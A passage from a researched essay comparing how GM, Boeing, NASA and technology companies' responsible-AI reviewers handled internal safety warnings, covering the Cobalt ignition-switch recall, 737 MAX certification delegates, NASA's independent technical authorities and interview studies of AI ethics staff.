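The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. GM at first counted 13 deaths. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran GM's compensation fund, accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid out $594.5 million (CNNMoney, 2015). His office rejected 91 percent of the 4,343 claims it received (Fortune, 2015), but it made no technical evaluations and disregarded any negligence by the driver. The switch was not necessarily the only cause of all 124 deaths, because 61 percent of the accepted claims involved another possible factor, such as drunk driving or an unworn seat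 belt (Autoblog, 2015).

### A safety defect filed as an inconvenience

GM's engineers knew from the start that the cars stalled. When they opened the first formal problem report on the Cobalt, one engineer classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue, and the committees that reviewed the report accepted that classification. They did not know that the airbags would fail when the key moved to "accessory". The people who understood the airbags worked in a different part of the company.

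Labeling the defect a non-safety problem had a large effect, because GM weighed repair costs only for such problems. In March 2005, engineers gave one committee two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. That September, a team considered a new switch and rejected it because the savings on warranty repairs would not have covered its cost. None of the committees reclassified the problem as one of safety, and Valukas told the senators that cost would not have counted if anyone had.

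DeGiorgio's unannounced repair in 2006 then misled the investigators. They could see that airbags failed far more often in older Cobalts than in cars from the 2008 model year onwards, but the part number indicated that all the cars had the same switch. Keeping an old number was common. O'Neal said that only about 40 percent of the 120,000 engineering changes Delphi made in 2013 came with a new one. But DeGiorgio also falsely told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch.

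### What the lawyers had in their files

Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, wrote the police report on a Cobalt crash that killed two young women in October 2006. He concluded that the ignition had slipped to "accessory" before the car hit trees, and that this had disabled the airbags. He also found similar complaints about other cars, and GM's own notice to dealers. His report went into what GM called a "rumor file". A paralegal retrieved it in 2007 to send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. According to Valukas, nobody in the legal department opened it after that until about March 2014.

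GM's outside counsel also warned the in-house lawyers directly. In October 2010, they advised that a jury might award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation to punish a company for outrageous conduct. Outside lawyers repeated the warning in July 2011, April 2012 and April 2013. They worked for GM and had no reason to exaggerate the victims' case. Punitive damages would have been a judgement on how GM had handled the defect, so the warnings concerned more than the cost of one claim.

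Millikin told the senators that neither he nor the board received any of these warnings. GM set aside no money for punitive damages.

In 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the cars. They seemed resigned to the engineers' slow pace, and the lawyer concluded, "We raise it with engineering and they decide." These lawyers believed they could only advise. Cooley's *DealBook Column Addresses Role of Counsel* recounts the exchange, which comes from Valukas's report.

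After April 2013, GM's lawyers had no excuse left for not escalating the defect. The family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt in 2010, was suing GM, and an expert for the family had taken apart and compared old and new switches. When the family's lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with the difference under oath that April, GM's outside counsel called the legal department the same day. Millikin accepted that his staff knew enough from then on to make the engineers act, but GM took another ten months to recall the cars.

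### No duty to report a pattern

The lawyers met regularly to discuss these crashes and settle the claims. According to *A Failure to Start*, an ACC Docket article by Evan Slavitt, the general counsel of another company, GM had one group of lawyers for safety and another for product liability lawsuits. Members of both groups sat on the committees that approved settlements, supported by engineers and claims administrators. The committees' main job was to estimate what a claim was worth. Some members thought they should also look for patterns that suggested a dangerous part, while others did not. Slavitt found no formal policy in Valukas's report that gave them this task.

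GM had written guidance on escalating problems, but it dealt with violations of law. In interviews, people at GM said that the duty to escalate also applied to safety. A junior lawyer could easily have concluded from the guidance that it did not cover a car that stalled, particularly if the engineers had called the stalling an inconvenience. One junior lawyer asked about a recall and was told that the engineers were already working on it. He told Valukas's team that he got the "vibe" that the lawyers had done all they could.

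The size of a proposed settlement also determined which cases reached Millikin. After the recall, he ordered that every case involving a death or serious injury come to him before settlement or trial, "regardless of the amount of the settlement proposal". His wording implies that smaller settlements had previously gone ahead without him.

A threshold of this kind is reasonable for controlling spending but poor at detecting danger. Suppose a general counsel reviews only settlements above $3 million. If a faulty part kills ten people and the company settles each case for $2 million, it pays $20 million and the general counsel sees none of the files. The size of a settlement also depends on who died. Senator Claire McCaskill, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that compensation for an 81-year-old victim is relatively small because she was near the end of her life. The same defect could therefore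 cross the threshold if it killed a young surgeon but not if it killed a pensioner. An AI company that escalated safety concerns only above a certain expected legal cost could miss serious dangers for the same reasons.

Slavitt doubts that the lawyers could have seen a pattern. He invents yearly counts of ignition-switch claims (3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10, 12) and sets them among larger counts for other parts, many of which also rise. A lawyer would need to know how many claims to expect, and how much that number varies by chance, before concluding that one part was failing. Claims can also rise because plaintiffs' lawyers hear of a successful case and look for others. People who already know which part was faulty will find the pattern obvious.

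This is a good reason not to expect the lawyers to have noticed a rising count, but they did not need one. Trooper Young found the cause by examining one crash closely. Slavitt replies to such evidence that plaintiffs can always find an expert to blame the product, and that outside counsel warn of punitive damages so routinely that in-house lawyers learn to discount the warnings. That might excuse ignoring one warning, but ignoring four in two and a half years about the same failure in the same car is harder to excuse. Slavitt accepts that the lawyers could have passed the outside experts' findings to GM's engineers, which would have required no statistical skill.

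### The GM nod and the GM salute

Valukas's witnesses had names for the habits that left the problem unresolved. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan, then left and did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at others to indicate that the responsibility belonged to someone else, according to the passage GM Authority (2014) quotes.

The number of committees made both habits easier. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas wrote that the switch passed through "an astonishing number" of them and that he could not work out who had made the decisions. A lawyer who had mentioned the problem to a committee could sincerely believe he or she had done enough. Some employees also took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed that GM's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta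 Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*.

With so many people involved and so few notes, any one person had little reason to expect blame for staying silent.

### Fear of speaking up

Most of the people in Valukas's account of GM knew only a piece of the problem and assumed that someone else was dealing with it, and no rule forced them to take it further. At Enron, by contrast, several people saw the problem clearly, objected and met resistance. Millikin offered some support for Valukas's account, saying that lawyers, including some he later dismissed, had often brought him other safety concerns. If that is right, they were not generally afraid to approach him. But he had an obvious interest in saying so, because it put the blame on the lawyers.

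The clear evidence of fear comes from outside the legal department. Steven Oakley, who worked on quality problems with GM's small cars, told Valukas's team he felt pressure to describe problems as inconveniences rather than safety issues. He had seen his predecessor, Courtland Kelley, "pushed out of the job" for insisting on safety. Oakley once put the word "stall" in a draft bulletin to dealers, knowing it would attract the regulator's attention, and GM's product investigators removed it.

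A Bloomberg Businessweek article in the Senate record describes Kelley's case. He ran a programme that inspected new cars and found sport-utility vehicles leaking fuel. GM recalled about 60,000 of them in April 2002. Kelley thought this was too few. That June he wrote to a senior manager, threatening to go to the authorities within 60 days. On the 63rd day, GM added 76,000 vehicles to the recall. That autumn it moved him to a "special assignment" in which, he said, he had no responsibilities. He sued in 2003. GM denied wrongdoing, and the court dismissed the case on procedural grounds without deciding whether he was right. A former GM product investigator disputes his claim that she resisted a recall because of its cost.

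Kelley's persistence apparently got dangerous vehicles repaired, but his colleagues also saw what happened to his career, so fear may have affected how GM classified the Cobalt's stalling in 2005. That fear could have affected the lawyers' decisions indirectly, because they later deferred to the engineers on whether there was a safety problem. Valukas's explanation probably fits the lawyers better than it fits the quality staff.

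### Was Valukas too kind to senior managers?

Valukas cleared Millikin and Mary Barra, who had become chief executive in January 2014, and found no deliberate cover-up. *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014), from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the report "an elaborate whitewash" that put the blame on incompetent engineers, lawyers and middle managers. It complained that Valukas had not found out who chose the weaker spring in 2001, and that he had set aside 2,004 claims of death and injury in the recalled models that GM had reported to NHTSA. Valukas had called these reports routine and outside the focus of his inquiry. They covered crashes of every kind, so they don't show how many people the switch killed or injured, but they were an obvious place to look for a pattern that GM had missed.

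The Center's best evidence against treating stalling as a matter of "convenience" is a 1976 federal court ruling against GM. The case involved a faulty fuel part, and the court listed the car stopping among the obvious hazards. GM had therefore already lost an argument that stalling was not dangerous. When a senator made a similar point, Barra replied that the whole industry at the time did not consider stalling alone a safety issue, since a car can also stall when it runs out of petrol. The regulator may have shared this view. According to Senator Edward Markey, officials at a 2004 meeting with GM agreed that stalling was not necessarily a safety problem. This makes the engineers' mistake easier to understand, but GM's lawyers had less excuse than its engineers for not knowing about the ruling.

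Other critics questioned the choice of investigator. New Economic Perspectives' *How Institutional Defects Get Ignored* (2014) points out that Jenner & Block had done securities work for GM, and that one of its lawyers had been GM's general counsel from 2006 to 2009. It also quotes a professor who defended the choice by arguing that Valukas would not sacrifice his own reputation for GM. This defence is weak by itself, because Enron's auditors also had a reputation to lose. The scope of the work is a better defence, because Vinson & Elkins had agreed to a narrow inquiry at Enron, whereas Valukas had full access to GM's staff and documents and published enough damaging detail for critics to use against the company.

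Even if Millikin did not know, there is still the question of whether he should have kept his job. McCaskill asked how he could have run a department without a system for bringing him repeated warnings of punitive damages. Barra replied that Millikin was a man of high integrity and did have a system, but that senior lawyers who had raised many other issues failed to use it for this one. Slavitt thinks Valukas was often unfair to the junior lawyers and suggests he may have been too lenient with their superiors. Junior lawyers rarely saw the senior ones, who were preoccupied with GM's bankruptcy in 2009, and interrupting them about what looked like an ordinary recall would have taken courage.

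McCaskill and Slavitt have the stronger argument. Even if Valukas was right about what the senior lawyers knew, those lawyers could have decided which cases had to come to them. Their not having been told is a weak defence because they had not required anyone to tell them.

Federal prosecutors later reached a harsher conclusion about the final two years. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and the public from the spring of 2012 until about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, a summary by the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a statement from the U.S. Department of Justice, the transportation secretary said that GM had "actively concealed the truth". Scattered responsibility explains much of what happened before 2012, but less of what happened once GM's own officials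 knew that the defect was killing people.

### Penalties and new rules

GM dismissed fifteen employees, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer, and disciplined five others. AP reported that more than half of the fifteen were senior legal and engineering executives. Millikin confirmed that dismissed employees had received payments they had not already earned. He stayed on at first, but by October 2014 he was planning to retire (Geier, 2014, *GM's top lawyer is out*).

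In May 2014 GM paid NHTSA $35 million, the maximum civil penalty, for failing to report the defect within five working days. In September 2015 prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and a scheme to conceal facts from the regulator, but they entered a deferred prosecution agreement that postponed the case and allowed it to be dropped if GM kept its promises. GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor of its safety reporting for the agreement's three-year term, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

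Barra's reforms changed who had to hear about a hazard. She created the post of vice president of global vehicle safety and gave its first holder, Jeff Boyer, direct access to her. Boyer also got his own chief legal adviser, who reported mainly to Millikin and secondarily to the head of product development. The Speak Up for Safety programme encouraged employees to report hazards and recognised those who did. GM added 35 safety investigators. It also set up a group of engineers to examine how the parts of a car work together, and Barra said they could overrule a colleague who classed a problem as an inconvenience. This addressed the classification error that had misdirected GM's handling of the Cobalt's switch since 2004.

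Millikin's rule sends cases to him based on death or serious injury instead of the amount of money at stake. His review still comes late, because he doesn't have to see a case until someone has been hurt and settlement or trial is close. When Senator Roy Blunt asked about triggering review earlier, Millikin said only that he had made other changes to improve the flow of information.

Most of the public evidence on whether the reforms worked comes from GM and dates from the reforms' first few months. By July 2014, according to Blunt, GM had recalled about 25 million cars in a year. Barra cited the smallest recalls, including 12 of fewer than 1,000 cars each, as a sign that GM was catching problems early. That is plausible, but Congress and federal prosecutors were investigating GM at the time, and almost any company would have recalled more cars under that pressure. Barra also said that employees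 had called her with concerns and that GM had resolved one within 24 hours. Calls to the chief executive during a scandal are weak evidence that a reporting programme works. Barra said she would also judge the change in culture by a staff survey that GM ran every 18 months. In the 2013 survey, according to Senator Barbara Boxer, employees were reluctant to report misconduct, and some feared retaliation.

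## Boeing and NASA: two ways to place safety engineers inside a programme

American carmakers certify their own cars, so GM needed no official's approval to sell the Cobalt. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but the manufacturer's own engineers do much of the checking. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of these embedded reviewers, whose signatures counted as the government's. NASA also puts engineers inside its programmes to judge safety, but it pays them from a separate budget and gives them different bosses.

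### Who appoints and pays Boeing's delegates

The FAA has relied on company engineers for more than 50 years, because its own staff is small and the manufacturers know their aircraft best. It used to approve each appointment itself. A programme created in 2005 let manufacturers choose the engineers instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing had too much sway vetting its own planes, FAA was warned* (2019). Under this programme, called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises the company, which then appoints and manages the engineers.

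Boeing paid its delegates, supervised them and decided their careers. The FAA could cancel a delegate's authority for poor work, but it rarely did, and in one case under the older system the process took more than three years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, quotes a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems. Under the old one, the engineer said, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would.

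Each delegate previously had a contact at the FAA. The new programme also put Boeing managers and advisers between the delegates and the FAA, partly to reduce the number of inquiries to the FAA's experts. An international panel of aviation regulators found that delegates could approach the FAA directly only on narrow technical points, which discouraged them from raising concerns.

The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. There were more than 60 delegates for each engineer. The FAA had planned to use delegates for familiar or low-risk designs and keep the critical ones for itself. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91.

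### A delegate's question about a sensor

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the plane was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

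On 17 December 2015 a Boeing engineer who was also a delegate emailed colleagues to ask, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The engineer also asked whether the software made any check. Colleagues largely dismissed the question. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, allowing it to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6 and to act at lower speeds.

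On a test flight that June, a pilot found that MCAS was undoing his adjustments. The same delegate looked at the flight data, saw that the plane was oscillating, and recommended that Boeing investigate through its system for tracking faults. Another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third engineer raised questions and was told the matter probably did not concern safety, although a pilot could end up fighting the software.

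A meeting on 22 June settled the matter. Participants approved a small change to address the test pilot's complaint, found "no real requirement violation" and ruled out further flight tests. According to the minutes, they concluded that other systems would react to a faulty sensor and that no redesign was needed. Nobody told the FAA about the delegate's concerns, and no rule required it.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

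Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activation and judged that a crew could manage it with well-understood techniques. As far as the emails show, this was a sincere engineering judgement, but Boeing had evidence against it. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four delegates wrote, reviewed, approved or received these documents, and the committee found no sign that any of the four told the FAA about the finding.

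The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure believes the FAA might have acted differently if it had known, which is likely but not certain. FAA test pilots knew about the more powerful MCAS but failed to tell other FAA offices. On two other questions, a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787, senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS, but no breach of the rules.

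Like GM's junior lawyers, the delegates thought their duty was narrow. They checked whether a design met the written requirements, but a design could meet them and still be dangerous. The delegate who asked about the sensor had found the right problem almost three years before the first crash, but lacked a reason, or an easy way, to take it outside Boeing after colleagues gave reasons to dismiss it.

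### The 2016 survey on undue pressure

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its delegates about undue pressure, and more than 520 of them, about a third, took part. Of these, 39 percent reported perceiving potential undue pressure, and four in five of that group had perceived it more than once. Among respondents, 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure. The delegates blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role as Boeing's experts and the FAA's representatives.

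Delegates who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer, so 39 percent could be too high for delegates as a whole. But that is still about 200 people, or more than one delegate in eight even if none of the others had ever felt pressure. The survey does not show how many gave in.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. This is a weak reply, because the people who feared the consequences of reporting it presumably knew how to as well.

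Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory rather than a delegate, tried almost every internal route to raise his concerns. In June 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were bypassing procedures, and he recommended stopping the production line. It took him more than five weeks to get a meeting. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Muilenburg, to Boeing's lawyers and, on 19 February 2019, to every member of the board. A company lawyer discussed his concerns with him, but no director replied, and the second crash came less than three weeks later. There is no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash, but his case shows that a right of appeal to the board is of little use if the directors do not answer.

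In February 2021, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, reported that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX, but that Boeing's structure did not ensure its delegates were adequately independent. Sometimes the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA (Dowling, 2021, *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*). An engineer in that position has to look for faults in their own work as well as their employer's.

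That month Boeing also agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases that included allegations of undue pressure on delegates, as HSToday reported.

### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept the delegates on Boeing's payroll but changed three of the conditions they worked under.

The FAA regained a say in appointments. Boeing still selects the candidates, but under the federal code, anyone selected since 1 January 2022 needs the FAA's approval (GovInfo). While the FAA decides, it may let a company appoint someone provisionally for up to 30 days (CustomsMobile).

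It became unlawful for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with a delegate's work, and those who do can face a civil penalty, according to Justia's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020). FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the delegate. A manager who quietly gives a stubborn delegate a slightly smaller pay rise would therefore be hard to catch. The definition also covers giving delegates other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA, which addresses the problem of engineers approving their own designs.

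Delegates also gained the right to contact FAA staff or ask their advice. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid this, according to the code's text on CustomsMobile. The engineer who asked about the sensor in 2015 could now ask the FAA the same question, though this provision does not require a delegate to do so. Another section requires the manufacturer to tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew.

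### Has the pressure stopped?

In 2021, before the new appointment rule took effect, the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's delegates and other staff. It concluded that Boeing's culture appeared to hamper open communication with the agency, and planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 employees in the unit, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight* reports that 35 percent described an environment that did not support independence, which would be about 11 people. Boeing said it had reminded managers to respect the unit's independence.

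One of these accounts shows how a company can get around a reviewer without overruling anyone. In CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*, an employee described having to explain to a manager why they had refused to approve something, and indicated that Boeing then looked for another member of the unit to approve it. Kraakman identified this weakness, and Boeing had hundreds of other employees who could sign.

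An expert panel required by the 2020 Act completed the fullest review in February 2024, after examining more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drawing on over 250 interviews. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, found that Boeing had reorganised how it managed its delegates, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But some opportunities remained, particularly in setting salaries and ranking employees for furlough (temporary layoff). Delegates and other employees also doubted that Boeing's hazard-reporting systems would protect them.

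In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, the agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the delegate had decided that the plane did not meet the standards. The case suggests that the FAA is enforcing the rules more seriously, but also that delegates still face schedule pressure under the new law.

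### Columbia and the case for separate funding

NASA changed its system after losing the space shuttle *Columbia*. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during the launch in January 2003 and struck the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit to look for damage, but shuttle managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

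The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report put as much weight on NASA's organisation as on the foam strike. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The people responsible for safety depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

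NASA first gave this authority to individual engineers who answered to its chief engineer. Since 2006, the engineering departments of its field centres, such as Johnson Space Center in Houston, have held it instead. NASA now has three kinds of technical authority, for engineering, safety and crew health.

At NASA, a programme's chief engineer works beside the programme manager, attends the same meetings and sees the same test results. But the engineer reports through the centre's engineering department to the centre director and the agency's chief engineer, and the programme does not fund the post. The manager remains responsible for the programme's success but cannot punish the engineer with a poor rating. The specialists who do much of the underlying analysis are less separate from the programme, since it pays for many of them.

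Suppose a programme manager wants to fly a capsule with a thruster that does not meet a safety standard. The manager cannot waive the standard alone. Before the manager can formally accept the risk, the technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable on its technical merits, and the astronauts or their representatives must consent to it. If the chief engineer refuses, the decision moves up a level in both the programme and the engineering department, and it can go as far as the NASA Administrator, who heads the agency.

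Anyone on the team can also start this process. Under NASA's rules, a person who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or lodge a formal dissent. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and present these together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal the result up to the Administrator. At Boeing, by contrast, the delegate's question about the sensor went no further than the minutes of a meeting among colleagues.

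A technical authority can force a decision upwards, but cannot overrule the Administrator. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because more foam might break off its tank. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overrode them, but he had to make the decision himself, openly and with their objections on record. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and landed safely, though this does not prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly.

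### Starliner

The flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested this system with a contractor's hardware. The capsule launched on 5 June 2024 with Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams aboard for a planned stay of about eight days at the space station. It leaked helium on the way, and five of its small manoeuvring thrusters failed as it approached, though four recovered.

Engineers spent the summer testing a thruster on the ground. They found that heat could make a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but they could not confidently predict how the thrusters would behave on the return flight. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the crew back safely. By early August, NASA managers were saying publicly that their own staff disagreed.

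On 24 August, after a formal review, NASA decided to send Starliner back empty. Bill Nelson, then the Administrator, cited the loss of the shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* when he explained the decision. The capsule landed safely in New Mexico two weeks later, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. The decision embarrassed Boeing and left two people in orbit for months. But uncertainty was enough to justify it, whereas in 2003 engineers who were uncertain about *Columbia*'s wing had not even obtained a photograph of it.

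NASA's later investigation report, released in February 2026, criticised both Boeing and NASA for how they had handled the flight. Starliner's thrusters had malfunctioned on uncrewed test flights, and NASA put people on board after accepting explanations that did not reach the root cause. NASA had also left so much of the work to Boeing that its own engineers did not fully understand the capsule. Staff described shouting in meetings about how to bring the crew home, and some felt that managers dismissed views that did not suit the outcome they wanted. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's Administrator, classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, and said that leadership and decision-making troubled him more than the hardware.

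The technical authorities had separate pay and a formal route for dissent, yet the capsule still launched with a problem nobody had properly explained. Independent engineers can assess only what they know, and Boeing and its suppliers had much of the knowledge. Formal dissent also takes some courage in a meeting where people are shouting, even for an engineer whose salary the programme manager doesn't control. The August decision is better evidence that the system works, although by then everyone had seen the thrusters fail.

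### The two systems compared

| | Boeing's delegates during the MAX's development | Boeing's delegates since the 2020 Act | NASA's technical authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Boeing | Boeing, with some room for retaliation through salaries | NASA, from money outside the programme |
| Appointment | Boeing, with little FAA involvement | Boeing selects and the FAA approves | The engineering, safety or medical organisation |
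| Removal | Boeing controls the job; the FAA can cancel the authority but rarely does | Largely unchanged, but interference by supervisors is unlawful | The same organisation, not the programme manager |
| Information | Close to the design; Boeing managers stand between delegates and the FAA | Close to the design; free to contact the FAA | Close to the programme, but dependent on contractors for some data |
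| Final say | The FAA, relying heavily on delegates' findings | The FAA, with more direct information | The NASA Administrator |

NASA's system better protects safety engineers' pay and positions, because the manager who wants to launch does not control the career of the engineer who objects. Boeing's system has a more independent final authority, because the FAA does not build or sell aircraft, whereas the NASA Administrator answers for the agency's schedule as well as its safety. That independence helped little on the MAX, because the FAA did not understand the design it was approving.

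## Responsible-AI reviewers in large technology companies

Responsible-AI reviewers at large technology companies look for harms in AI products, such as a hiring tool that favours men or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Most have not been able to hold up a product by refusing to sign, as a Boeing delegate could with an airliner. American law lets companies release most of these products without a regulator's approval, so the reviewers have only the powers their employers give them.

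Three groups of researchers have interviewed responsible-AI staff about their work. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 employees, academics and consultants. Most had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, but four worked in machine learning without that focus. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 AI ethics staff from eight companies between February and July 2023, when product teams were racing to add generative AI.

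### Persuasion in place of authority

Engineers and product managers usually welcomed the reviewers in principle but resisted when a recommendation threatened the schedule. A former reviewer told Ali and colleagues that nobody was hostile, but teams would say they had no time because they had to launch. Another said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a release.

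Reviewers who could not order a change learned to persuade product teams to make it. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure they were present when he presented his results.

Formal procedures did not always give reviewers more power. At a company that, according to Ahlawat and colleagues, had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist brought in three months before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Reviewers generally had far more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, and even measurement could depend on the product team. In one case, reviewers had to write their own programs to collect a product's outputs because the product team had not given them access to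 a version that matched what customers would use.

Several interviewees did not want the final say. They saw their role as providing information, and one argued that product managers should decide because a model also has to be useful and affordable. That is reasonable for ordinary trade-offs, but when a hazard is serious, it leaves the decision to someone whose main responsibility is the launch.

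Where no rule required a review, reviewers worked with the teams that were willing. Ahlawat and colleagues found that these teams often had members with a personal interest in ethics and time to spare. This probably draws reviewers' attention away from the products that need it most, since a team that ignores a reviewer's messages may also be ignoring hazards in its product. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. They also interviewed a director at a company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed.

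Legal requirements gave reviewers their best leverage. One reviewer told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Another saw "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it would hurt the product badly and there was no legal risk. Reviewers also gained influence during public scandals, but they usually lost it as the scandals faded.

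Some companies had gone further. A few required an assessment at the start of a project, which could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval. Others required named people to approve each stage of a high-risk release. Participants in a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues at a machine-learning conference wanted people at several levels of a company to have a veto. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, so their recommendation is better evidence that reviewers felt they lacked this power than that vetoes work.

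### Metrics, reorganisations and personal risk

Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, such as monthly users, that every team tries to raise. A reviewer's success is harder to count because it consists of harms that did not happen. A doctoral student who had interned at a large company described his job as looking for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. *Columbia*'s engineers had faced the same burden of proof. The student never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept favouring engagement.

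The same intern had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations do particular damage to reviewers who rely on persuasion. A reviewer can spend a year winning a product manager's trust, only for the manager to move to another division and be replaced by a stranger with a launch in six weeks. If the release procedure required the reviewer's approval, the reviewer would still have the power to object after the reorganisation.

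Objecting also carried personal risk. One reviewer, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left that company because he expected to find a problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Another said it was risky to call loudly for more brakes because the process made no provision for it. Ali and colleagues found that these pressures often fell hardest on people from marginalised groups, who were more likely to feel they had to speak up. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs shortly before or after the interviews. A reviewer whose whole team looks optional has another reason to avoid annoying the people who decide budgets, even though layoffs differ from retaliation.

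### Limits of the interviews

None of these studies can show how often reviewers stop or change a launch. To measure this, researchers would need a list of products, the reviewers' recommendations and the decisions that followed. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees often admitted they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. Some may have had more influence than they realised, for instance if a manager quietly dropped a feature after reading their analysis.

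The people who agreed to talk may also be unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many of those who refused cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Frustrated reviewers may be more willing to talk than contented ones, but the most frightened may say nothing, so the bias could run in either direction. All three research teams also found some participants through other participants, which tends to bring in people who know one another and share a view.

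The agreement among the studies is still some evidence, since they covered different years and many companies. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 percent of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure doesn't measure how many of their other recommendations were implemented. The interviews describe conditions between 2019 and 2023, and companies have reorganised this work since then.

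### Google and Microsoft

Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru as evidence that people could suffer for objecting. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw a research paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper had come in too late for proper internal review and had ignored relevant research.

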